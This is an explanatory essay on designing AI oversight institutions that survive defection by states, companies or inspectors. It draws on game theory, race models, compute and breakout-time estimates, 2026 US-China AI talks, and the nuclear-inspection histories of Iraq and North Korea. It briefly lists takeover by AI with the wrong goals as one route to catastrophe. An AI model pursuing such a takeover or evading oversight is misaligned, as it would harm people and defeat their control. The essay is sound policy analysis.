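# Designing oversight institutions for advanced AI that remain robust when some participants defect

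## What oversight institutions for advanced AI do, and what counts as defection

An oversight institution for advanced AI is a body, or a set of bodies, that sets rules for how people develop or use AI, checks whether developers and states follow them, and can respond when they do not. Nuclear technology has had one since 1957, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors visit reactors and fuel plants and measure the material there. No comparable international body exists for AI yet, though researchers and governments have proposed many. All of these proposals face the problem that some of the states and companies an institution depends on will stay out, cheat or leave, and some of the overseers may be untrustworthy too.

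### The four jobs

Setting rules means specifying what developers and states must or must not do, in terms that can be tested. For example, a rule might require developers to notify an agency before any training run above a stated size. A rule against "dangerous AI" would be too vague for an inspector to measure compliance. Checking, or verification, means gathering evidence about whether developers and states comply. Deciding means judging what that evidence shows. If a data centre draws more electricity than its owner declared, someone has to rule whether the cause is a forbidden training run, a lawful job that the owner forgot to list, or a faulty meter. Responding covers whatever follows, from a private question to the loss of access to chips.

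Several bodies can share this work. For example, IAEA inspectors check states' nuclear activities, the agency's Board of Governors decides whether a state is in non-compliance, and the UN Security Council can then order sanctions. But each handover gives a defector's allies a chance to delay the response.

A participant is any state, company or overseer whose conduct the arrangement depends on, whether or not it has joined. This includes the inspectorate itself and any government that hosts large data centres but has not joined, since that government's choices help determine whether the rules achieve their purpose.

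Most proposed rules apply to compute, the computing power used to train and run AI. In a training run, a developer adjusts a model's internal numbers by passing a vast quantity of data through it. The run's size is usually measured by the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. A leading AI chip of the mid-2020s, such as Nvidia's H200, performs very roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40 per cent of that rate, 100,000 such chips would finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 29 days, and 10,000 would need most of a year. Chips on this scale are hard to hide, and few firms can make them. The Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC of Taiwan manufactures most of the leading chips, and American firms, above all Nvidia, design most of them. Governments can therefore count and withhold chips, which they cannot do with ideas. However, a fixed FLOP limit grows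 looser every year because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations.

### Five kinds of defection

Defection takes five forms:

- Staying outside. A state with large data centres declines to sign, and its companies train whatever they like.
- Cheating in secret. A member declares most of its data centres and trains a forbidden model in one that it left off the list.
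- Breaking the rules openly. A government announces that national security overrides the limit, exceeds it, and keeps its seat.
- Withdrawing. A member gives the notice that the treaty requires, waits out the period, and leaves with the chips that it bought while in good standing.
- Misusing a position as overseer. An inspector passes a company's secrets to a government at home, or a board member votes down every finding against an ally.

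This use of "defection" is broader than the legal one, since a state that never joined or that withdrew under the agreement's rules has not broken a promise. The argument for the broader use is that the harm from a dangerous training run does not depend on whether its owner signed. A designer who counts only cheating as defection will have no plan for a member that leaves lawfully and takes its compute with it. The legal distinction still matters when choosing a response, because it is easier to justify punishing a state for breaking its word than punishing one that never gave it.

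The five forms of defection also differ in how visible they are to other participants. Participants can notice an open breach or a withdrawal without an inspector, while secret cheating is harmful largely because it goes unnoticed. Misuse by an overseer is arguably the worst case, since that overseer handles the evidence about everyone else. A single participant can also move from one form to another, for example by cheating secretly for a year and then withdrawing when inspectors get close.

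### Robustness as a claim that someone can test

An oversight institution is robust if harm stays within a stated limit when a stated number or kind of participants defect. Anyone who calls a design robust should be able to fill in the values in the statement "harm stays below X if up to f of n participants defect in manner Y." Engineers of fault-tolerant computers make the same kind of claim about how many machines in a network can fail or send false messages before the network gives wrong answers.

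Suppose that ten states together hold 100 units of compute. The largest holds 40 units, the next holds 28, and the other eight hold 4 each. Suppose also that training a forbidden model takes 20 units running for a year, and that nobody can stop a state once it has left. If four small states leave and pool their chips, they have only 16 units, but five would have the 20 they need. Either of the large states has enough on its own. The institution is therefore robust to four withdrawals only if all four are small states. If any state might withdraw, the correct value of f is zero.

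A claim can be evasive in this way about any of its letters. A headcount f means little where participants are very unequal. A design may survive four withdrawals but fail against one corrupt overseer, so a claim that leaves out Y, the kind of defection, has almost no content. X needs a unit, such as the size of the largest unauthorised run, the months of warning before it finishes, or expected deaths. Even a complete claim is conditional. It doesn't give the probability that a fifth small state will leave, and a design can meet its specification and still fail because its designers chose f too low.

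### Two games

Game theory offers two simple models of why a participant might defect when mutual restraint would suit everyone better than a mutual race. Each has two states, A and B, which either restrain their AI development or race. The payoffs are illustrative, with A's before B's, and higher is better. In the prisoner's dilemma they look like this:

| | B restrains | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
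| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by restraining. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by restraining. Racing is better for A in both cases, and B faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 1 each instead of the 3 each they would get if both restrained.

The assurance game, also called the stag hunt, differs only in that each side prefers restraint if it is sure the other will show restraint too.

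| | B restrains | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B shows restraint, A now does better with restraint (a payoff of 4) than with racing (3). If B races, A does better with racing (2) than with restraint (0). A's best choice therefore depends on p, the probability it assigns to B's restraint. A's expected payoff is 4p from restraint and 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2, from racing, so restraint is better when p is above two-thirds.

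In the prisoner's dilemma, the same calculation gives 3p for restraint and 4p + 1 for racing, so racing is better at every value of p. This is why the remedies differ. In an assurance game, good verification can be enough, because evidence that raises p from one-half to nine-tenths changes what A wants to do. In a prisoner's dilemma, evidence that B will show restraint only makes A more confident of getting 5 by racing. The institution therefore has to change the payoffs themselves, by penalizing racing or rewarding restraint. With these numbers, a penalty of more than 2 for racing would be enough if it were certain to be imposed, but someone must be able and willing to impose it.

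Assurance is harder to achieve with more players. Suppose ten states have the payoffs of the assurance game, and a single racer among the other nine is enough to spoil restraint for the rest. If each of the nine is 95 per cent likely to show restraint, independently of the others (again an illustrative figure), the chance that all nine do so is 0.95⁹, or about 63 per cent. That is below the two-thirds threshold, so the ten states would race even though each is quite trustworthy. Now suppose the arrangement can absorb one defector without serious harm. The chance that at most one of the nine races is about 93 per cent, which is above the threshold, so restraint becomes the better choice. Robustness therefore limits the damage after a defection and also gives cautious states a reason to show restraint in the first place.

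Repetition can make cooperation worthwhile even in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that the two states play ten rounds and each picks one of two policies: always race, or restrain until the other side races and then race in every remaining round. Two states with the conditional policy earn 30 each. A state that always races against a conditional partner earns 5 once and then 1 in each of the other nine rounds, for a total of 14, while its partner earns 9. Two states that always race earn 10 each. Each state now does best by matching the other's policy (30 against 14 if the other is conditional, 10 against 9 if it always races), which makes the choice of policy an assurance game. The conditional policy is better whenever the probability p that the other state is also conditional exceeds 1 in 17, so cooperation requires little trust.

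Repeated interaction can sustain cooperation only under certain conditions, and AI may strain all of them. Each side has to see what the other did in the previous round, which secret cheating prevents. Each has to care enough about later rounds, which depends on how heavily it discounts the future. There must also be no final round that both can foresee, because neither side would have a reason to hold back in that round, and the same reasoning would then apply to the round before it. A government that expects one successful training run to give it a permanent lead believes it is already in the final round.

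### Where international oversight stands in December 2026

No agreement between the United States and China requires either country to limit AI development. The two governments do have a dialogue and an alert channel, both less than a year old. Measures such as the voluntary White House Accord, the EU's AI Act and American state laws apply to companies.

The United States and China agreed to new talks on AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May 2026, according to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). Former officials told Chow that such talks give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, which would be useful even if the talks never produced any rules. The first session took place in September as part of the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). A Chinese report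 on the same briefing, 华尔街见闻's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, names Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as the leads. Economic officials therefore run the AI talks, which could plausibly end if trade negotiations broke down over tariffs.

President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that month produced the present arrangement. The White House published the American terms in its *Fact Sheet* (2026), and Xinhua published the Chinese terms in *Urgent* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both governments, and their texts nearly match. Both include a dialogue on risks and benefits, a further exchange in November ("by November" in the White House text), and a bilateral channel for incidents. But the White House calls the subject "Super Intelligence", or SI, the Trump administration's term for all AI, while the Chinese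 text uses "AI" throughout. The White House said both sides had agreed to use its term, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Most researchers reserve "superintelligence" for AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks, so a reader who uses the word that way could think "SI incident" covers far fewer events than the White House means.

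As the summit closed, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* that it had produced no formal AI agreement. Berkowitz pointed out that neither side had made clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what notice each owed the other. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) added that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

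Bessent set out the American aims on 10 November. He expected the United States and China to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, and to use the channel for direct warnings of serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The plan included no commitment to slow development (ChinaTechNews.com, *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

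Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and accounts of what they agreed differ. Trump told NBC that both sides favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's second-hand report of the interview, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026) mentions no military agreement. According to that report, Xi called for closer communication to prevent AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, and Trump named superintelligence as one of several fields for more cooperation.

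Bessent's wording also varied within the interview between "any military decisions" and a "major military operation". A single drone strike would fall under the first phrase but might not fall under the second. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* more than a week later that neither government had explained how the pledge would work.

Neither Bessent's remarks to CNBC about the November exchange nor the Chinese readout of it mentions a separate session of the dialogue or any document from one. The two sides did agree to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The leaders expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

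The two governments have started on the first of the four jobs, with a pledge that might become a rule once somebody defines its terms. The incident channel carries only what each side chooses to send, so it does not amount to checking, and no joint body exists to decide whether either side has broken its word. Responses remain unilateral. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese firms rent. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists chips and export controls among the disputes that the summit left open.

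The arrangement gives each side frequent chances to respond to the other's conduct, through four summits in a year and working groups between them. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw the September outcome as an attempt to make stability "more durable and institutionalized".

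The governments are probably playing different games on different subjects. Bessent said that the military pledge had "nothing to do with competition", which is how a player in an assurance game would talk. In the same interview he called the American technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which sounds much more like the prisoner's dilemma. Officials have reasons to sound cooperative whatever they intend, so such statements are weak evidence. But if they are roughly sincere, a pledge on human control of weapons mainly needs a way for each side to confirm that the other is keeping it, which is difficult when the proof is inside a military command system. A limit on how capable AI may become would need the same verification, plus penalties or rewards large enough to outweigh the value of being ahead.

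## Deciding how much defection the arrangement must survive

The values of f in the ten-state example came only from how much compute each state held. A full specification starts with a list of everyone whose conduct matters, what each could do, why they might do it, and how much harm would follow. The table below gives illustrative entries for the same ten states, assuming that a forbidden model needs 20 units of compute for a year.

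| Participant | Capability | Motive to defect | Harm if it defects alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State A | 40 units | Expects to win a race | Trains the forbidden model in a year |
| State B | 28 units | Fears that A is cheating | Trains the forbidden model in a year |
| Each of eight small states | 4 units | Earns money by renting out chips | None at first, but it can add to a pool |
| A company in A | 12 of A's units | Is losing customers to rivals | None unless it rents 8 more units |
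| The chief inspector | No compute | Is loyal to a home government | Conceals any of the others |

The capability column is more reliable than the motive column. Outsiders can estimate capability from satellite photographs and chip sales, but they mostly have to guess at motives, which can change with an election. Designers should therefore never discount a dangerous capability because a participant's motives seem friendly. State A gets an f of zero even if A drafted the treaty. Motives are more useful for choosing a remedy, since evidence about A's conduct might reassure B but would do little about A's ambition.

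The list should also show which participants are likely to defect together. If all eight small states depend on the same patron, the designer should count them as one participant with 32 units.

### Sum, weakest link and best shot

The harm column depends on how the participants' efforts combine. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguished three rules for how individual contributions determine the amount of a public good that everyone receives. The amount equals the total of the contributions under the usual sum rule, the smallest contribution under the weakest-link rule, and the largest under the best-shot rule. The economist Scott Barrett later sorted global problems in much the same way. Cutting greenhouse gases follows the sum rule. Eradicating smallpox was a weakest-link problem, because the virus could spread again from the last infected country. Deflecting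 an asteroid would be a best-shot problem, because one successful effort would be enough.

Suppose ten states each choose a level of restraint from 0 to 10, and nine choose 10 while one chooses 1. The world gets 91 per cent of the possible protection under the sum rule, but 10 per cent under the weakest-link rule.

Different AI risks fall under different rules. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists five routes to catastrophe, defined as at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad. The paper defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that at least matches the most competent humans in every cognitive field. Three of the routes are weakest-link problems, because one project or one attacker is enough to cause each: a takeover by AI with the wrong goals, the misuse of obedient AI by whoever controls it, and a preventive war to stop a rival from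 building AGI. The other two are closer to sums. In one, repeated disruptions wear down a society's ability to recover, and in the other, people gradually hand over power to AI systems.

Best-shot problems arise mainly in developing remedies. If one laboratory finds a reliable way to align AI with human intentions, the others don't need to find it again, but they all have to use it, so adoption is a weakest-link problem.

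Where harm grows with the number of violators, an institution can tolerate some cheating and concentrate on keeping the total down. Where one reckless and capable project could be enough for catastrophe, the value of partial compliance depends on how risky each project is and whether the risks are independent. If any such project would certainly cause a catastrophe, partial compliance only delays it. Suppose instead that ten projects each have an independent 5 per cent chance of causing one. The combined risk is about 40 per cent, and stopping nine of them reduces it to 5 per cent. If each project has a 90 per cent chance, stopping nine only reduces the risk from near certainty to 90 per cent. The benefit also shrinks if all ten use the same flawed training method, because ten projects may then be hardly more dangerous than one, and stopping nine would achieve little beyond delay.

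One apparent advantage of the weakest-link rule is that nobody can rely on others to make up for their own neglect. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer had people contribute in turn under all three rules. The results strongly confirmed the prediction that free riding is least common under weakest link and most common under best shot. But Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024) found in *One bad apple spoils the barrel?* that when subjects did not know how much the group had to contribute, the uncertainty was especially damaging under the weakest-link rule. A limit on AI resembles this harder case, because nobody knows the scale of training at which AI becomes dangerous. However, laboratory games for small stakes are only weak evidence about governments.

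### The number of racers and what they know

The list of participants also determines how many projects might race each other. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition affects the care each project takes. In the model, n teams each have a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and each chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the enmity between teams. When μ is large, skill matters much more for winning than cutting corners does.

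Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Cutting safety by a tiny amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s × e. The cut also adds a risk of ε to the 1/n of cases in which the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en), so the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. Armstrong and colleagues derived similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 3 and e = 1 (illustrative values), the formulas give these chances of disaster:

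| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 40% |
| Its own capability | 15% | 50% |
| Everyone's capability | 30% | 54% |

More teams make the race more dangerous here, and so does more information. A leader who can see that the second team is close behind has a reason to cut corners. Lower enmity greatly reduces the risk. With e = 0.5, the three figures for five teams fall to 0, 17 and 33 per cent. But when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, extra teams reduce the risk (from 1.3 per cent with two teams to 0.5 per cent with five at μ = 10), because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to beat more rivals. Public information can also be safer than private information when μ and enmity are both low.

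This is compatible with the assurance game, in which information makes cooperation easier, because the information there is about what a rival is doing, whereas in the race model it is about how capable the rival is. An inspectorate could therefore confirm that each member stayed below a limit without revealing how close each one came to it.

AI companies have recently begun disclosing more. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training, and proposed common limits based on it and other measurements. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded with Anthropic's record. In the race model such disclosures would add to the danger, but that model does not include agreed limits, which Pachocki wants to base on the data. Armstrong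 and colleagues themselves noted that secrecy can hinder trust. Their model also assumes a single race, equal enmity among all competitors and no authority able to stop anyone, so its percentages are not forecasts.

### How far behind the followers are

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give rough estimates of how much time partial restraint would gain. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favours a worldwide halt. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A US–China agreement without enforcement elsewhere would last until the next closest actor caught up, "likely in a couple of years". Both figures measure the time to parity with today's leaders, and Scher and colleagues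 add that nobody knows how far those leaders are from superintelligence.

Most of the evidence from 2026 on the first figure compares closed American models with open-weight models, which anyone can download. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so the gap is a reasonable proxy for China's lag. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days from when a public closed model first matched each open model's score to when the open model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was still the best open model, and the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 175 days behind on release.

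Other measurements give somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average since January 2026 at four months, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives about 4.4 months based on the length of tasks models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. The private figure is probably the better guide, since developers cannot tune a model to questions they have never seen.

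All of these figures leave out models that companies have not released. Anthropic's charts include three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, and 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that the November model scored well above the company's best public model. The six-month estimate therefore looks about right, and perhaps slightly low.

China is much further behind in compute. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) counted cooling units in satellite images to estimate that one of China's largest AI data centres has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90 per cent interval of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times as much. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the Chinese centre will grow to the equivalent of only 141,000 H100s by early 2028.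 In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much compute as Nvidia across all chips.

Chinese developers are not limited to domestic chips, however. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (Авдеев, 2026) relays a South China Morning Post report that foreign cloud services give China access to about a million H100-equivalents this year, about 12 times Horinger's capacity. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post based on press reports, adds smuggled chips and the outputs of American models, which Chinese companies use as training data. Parekh reports that Washington and the American companies moved to block all three channels in November and puts the US lead at nine months. If that figure is right, the lag depends partly on policy.

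*America First*, a newsletter essay from August 2026, argues that the United States could perhaps slow down alone, because the case for coordination assumes that China could overtake it. The compute figures give this some support, but a follower does not need the biggest data centre in the world to match a leader that has stopped. According to Kaplan, Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ FLOP to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. At 40 per cent of peak speed, Horinger could finish a run of that size in about 36 days if a single job could use the whole site.

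In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), LessWrong user backslashN called Anthropic's figure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring compute, since clusters too small to monitor might soon be enough. Another user replied that "most" does not rule out the strongest models having used more. Developers also need compute for experiments, not only for the final run. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said compute remains an important foundation for research. He also said that a 10²⁶ threshold could miss capable models, and that since June the company has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers.

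The "couple of years" for a US–China agreement is much harder to check because none of these measurements covers whichever state would come third. That state could start from downloaded Chinese weights only months behind the frontier, so its main obstacle would be a lack of compute to go further.

### Breakout time

Breakout time is the time a defector needs, from the start of a violation, to reach the capability the rules are meant to prevent. The simplest estimate uses effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. If a defector needs G times the effective compute it has, and efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, the gap closes after t years, when gᵗ = G. The breakout time is therefore t = ln(G)/ln(g) years.

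The prospects of a defector with 100 times too little compute depend mainly on g, the factor by which the compute needed for a given performance falls each year, and estimates of g differ widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a range of two to six. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) collects several estimates. One is 2.7, which corresponds to the compute requirement halving every 8.4 months. Another, based on falling prices for running open models, is 3.2, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.5 to 6.8. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) puts g at about six. It also compares individual pairs of models directly, which gives values from 2 to 400 with a median of about ten, but it calls this method quite unreliable.

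| Yearly efficiency gain g | Years to close a 100-fold gap |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 6.6 |
| 2.7 | 4.6 |
| 3.2 | 4.0 |
| 6 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 2.0 |

Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities, which makes the lower rows of the table more plausible but does not establish which one is right. Errors in G matter less because the formula uses its logarithm. If the defector is 1,000 times short, the answer at g = 6 rises only from 2.6 years to 3.9.

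By the formula, a 14-fold deficit like Horinger's should take about a year and a half to make up at g = 6, yet Chinese models trail by months. The most likely reason is that their developers were never limited to their own largest site or their own ideas. The formula leaves out theft of a finished model, which closes the gap at once, and growth in the defector's hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that the compute a dollar buys grows about 1.3-fold a year. On a fixed budget, that growth would cut 2.6 years to 2.2.

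The yearly gain g is also unlikely to stay constant once AI does more of the research. If it were 6, 12 and 24 in successive years (again illustrative), the defector would need about 2.1 years. It is hard for outsiders to establish how much AI already speeds up this work. METR, an independent evaluator, had extensive access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible readings.

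Other omissions make the formula too pessimistic. It assumes the defector progresses as fast as the whole world, even though much of the world's progress comes from companies with far more compute for experiments. Many improvements also work best in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example in which one technique raises efficiency 1.1 times in a small run and 4 times in a run 100,000 times larger. A defector with few chips would get mostly the smaller gains. The formula also leaves out the time the training run takes.

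Efficiency gains also weaken the original claim about the ten states. Four small states that pool their compute have 16 of the 20 units they need. At g = 6 they could start the forbidden run after about six weeks, and a single small state with 4 units could start after 11 months. A value of f therefore needs an expiry date. A defensible claim for these states would be "no forbidden run can start within ten months if one small state leaves, provided that efficiency grows no faster than sixfold a year and nobody outside supplies chips or stolen models." This delay is useful only if the other members can notice, decide and act within ten months.

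### Does a single defector make an agreement pointless?

MIRI's essay on states outside the agreement describes how they could undermine it, then answers that objection. A single incautious project that reaches superintelligence would cancel out every member's restraint. If careful developers slow down while reckless ones continue, the reckless ones are more likely to reach it first. Researchers may also move to countries without limits, and companies facing foreign competition may lobby their governments to stay out.

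The objection is strongest when a rival is certain to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how advocates of racing see the payoffs: 4 for racing alone, 3 each for mutual restraint, 2 each for a mutual race, and 0 for restraint while the other side races. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that any race, by either side or both, also exposes both to an expected loss of L from catastrophe. Against a rival that races, restraint gives −L and racing gives 2 − L, so racing is still better. Against a rival that shows restraint, racing gives 4 − L and restraint gives 3, so restraint is better if L is above 1. In that case the two sides are in an assurance game, and restraint is the better choice if the chance that the rival will also show restraint exceeds 2/(1 + L). This threshold falls as the expected loss grows, from one-half at L = 3 to one-fifth at L = 9. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum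 add that a rival is not certain to race and that each side's choice influences the other's.

Even an agreement that only delays a defector can be worth having. Suppose researchers have a 10 per cent chance each year of finding a reliable way to build superintelligence safely. Their chance of success would be about 24 per cent within 2.6 years and about 50 per cent within 6.6 years. Advocates of racing object that safety researchers learn mostly from the newest models, so they may learn little in years without new ones. If so, the yearly chance of success falls during a pause and the delay is worth less.

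MIRI replies that most states outside the agreement could not exploit the others' restraint. A coalition that includes the United States, China and the main chip-making countries could deny those states new chips, watch for large projects and, as a last resort, disrupt them, while the states' existing chips wear out. MIRI concedes that better algorithms might eventually cancel this advantage, but expects that to take a state with little compute "many years". If algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold each year (g = 6), a state with a hundredth of the compute it needs would make up the shortfall in only 2.6 years. MIRI's expectation holds only if an isolated state improves its algorithms much more slowly than the world does now. If its efficiency grew by half each year, for example, it would need about 11 years. Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well as training runs, and on these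 figures the research limits could determine whether the delay lasts less than three years or more than ten.

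## What happened when members of other regimes cheated

For decades, governments have tried to detect violations of treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, missiles, and ozone-depleting gases, and to respond in time. All of these treaties have been violated, and some violations stayed secret for ten years or more. Inspectors caught one country within a year, but it still went on to build nuclear weapons.

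### Iraq and the buildings next door

The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) forbids its members to acquire nuclear weapons, apart from the five that already had them. Each of the others signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement, under which it declares its nuclear material and IAEA inspectors check the accounts. Iraq joined in 1969. Thorne (1992), in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, reported that inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research centre twice a year. Iraq's declared facilities there took up little more than a quarter of the site.

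Iraq ran a weapons programme in other parts of Tuwaitha and at many other sites. The Washington Institute dates the programme to the early 1980s and estimates that it would have produced a small arsenal by the mid-1990s. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also started a crash programme to make a bomb out of highly enriched uranium that was already under safeguards, according to the Institute for Science and International Security. The crash programme is harder for a designer of oversight to deal with, because the inspectors' accounts of that uranium were correct and would have stayed correct until the day Iraq took it. An inspector who counts the chips in a declared data centre twice a year has the same problem.

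Iraq's uranium enrichment programme was exposed only after Iraq lost the Gulf War. On 3 April 1991 the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare everything and admit inspectors. Iraq replied on 18 April that it had no weapons-usable material. In May the inspectors visited a bombed site at Tarmiya, where Iraq said it had made transformers, and noticed that the electricity supply was far too large for that. Reconnaissance photographs then showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha. These were magnets for calutrons, machines that enrich uranium electromagnetically, which the United States had given up decades earlier once it had a better process. When guards at a military camp kept the inspectors out, two of them climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back. Their colleagues followed it and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles carrying the equipment. On 7 July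 Iraq admitted that it had pursued three methods of enrichment and had never reported nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium.

Inspectors with almost unlimited rights in a defeated country needed three months to find what roughly ten years of ordinary inspections had missed. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) collects experts' explanations for why the ordinary inspections were so limited. The negotiators of the early 1970s assumed that national intelligence agencies would find secret plants and report them. They also thought that most states could not build a complete fuel cycle alone, that no government would accept inspectors moving freely around its territory, and that the IAEA had no good way to find hidden sites. The assumption about intelligence agencies failed in Iraq, and the others, though reasonable at the time, stopped being true.

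The IAEA made part of the repair quickly, by taking environmental samples and demanding design information earlier, once it realised that its existing agreements already allowed both. The rest needed new law. The Additional Protocol, whose model text dates from 1997, requires a state to declare more (centrifuge factories and uranium mines, for example) and lets inspectors visit places that the state has not declared. But each state has to ratify its own protocol, and after almost three decades many have not. In 2024 the IAEA had comprehensive agreements in force with 182 states and protocols with 137 of them (138 by June 2025). It could conclude for only 75 of those 137 states that all nuclear material was in peaceful use.

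An assurance game needs inspectors who catch cheats, but it also needs other states to believe those inspectors when they find nothing, as Iraq's later history shows. The IAEA told the Security Council that it had no unresolved nuclear disarmament issues in Iraq as of December 1998. Kelley (2023), a former inspector, writes in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that by 2003 the agency had thoroughly documented that Iraq had no nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded anyway. Their disbelief was understandable, because Iraq had lied so often by then.

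### North Korea, where detection worked

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985 but had no comprehensive safeguards agreement in force until April 1992. It sent the IAEA its first report on 4 May. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* reports that inspectors found a mismatch between the plutonium North Korea had declared and the waste from making it, which suggested that there was undeclared plutonium. They asked to see two sites that looked like waste stores, and North Korea refused. In February 1993 the IAEA's director general invoked a rarely used right to a special inspection. North Korea refused that too, then announced that it was leaving the NPT. On 1 April, less than eleven months after the first report, the Board of Governors found North Korea in non-compliance and referred it to the Security Council.

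The Security Council called on North Korea to comply. According to a history hosted by the United Nations, North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. It continued to obstruct inspectors, and in May 1994 it unloaded its reactor so hastily that the IAEA could no longer determine how much plutonium the fuel had produced. That October, North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze the reactor and the reprocessing plant in exchange for the promise of two modern power reactors. IAEA staff stayed at the Yongbyon nuclear complex to monitor the freeze.

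The freeze lasted eight years. It ended after American officials reported in October 2002 that North Korea had admitted to a secret enrichment programme, and the suppliers of its fuel oil stopped deliveries. North Korea cut the IAEA's seals on 22 December, expelled the inspectors five days later and declared its withdrawal from the NPT, effective 11 January 2003. The Security Council expressed concern in April 2003 and imposed sanctions in October 2006, after North Korea tested a nuclear bomb.

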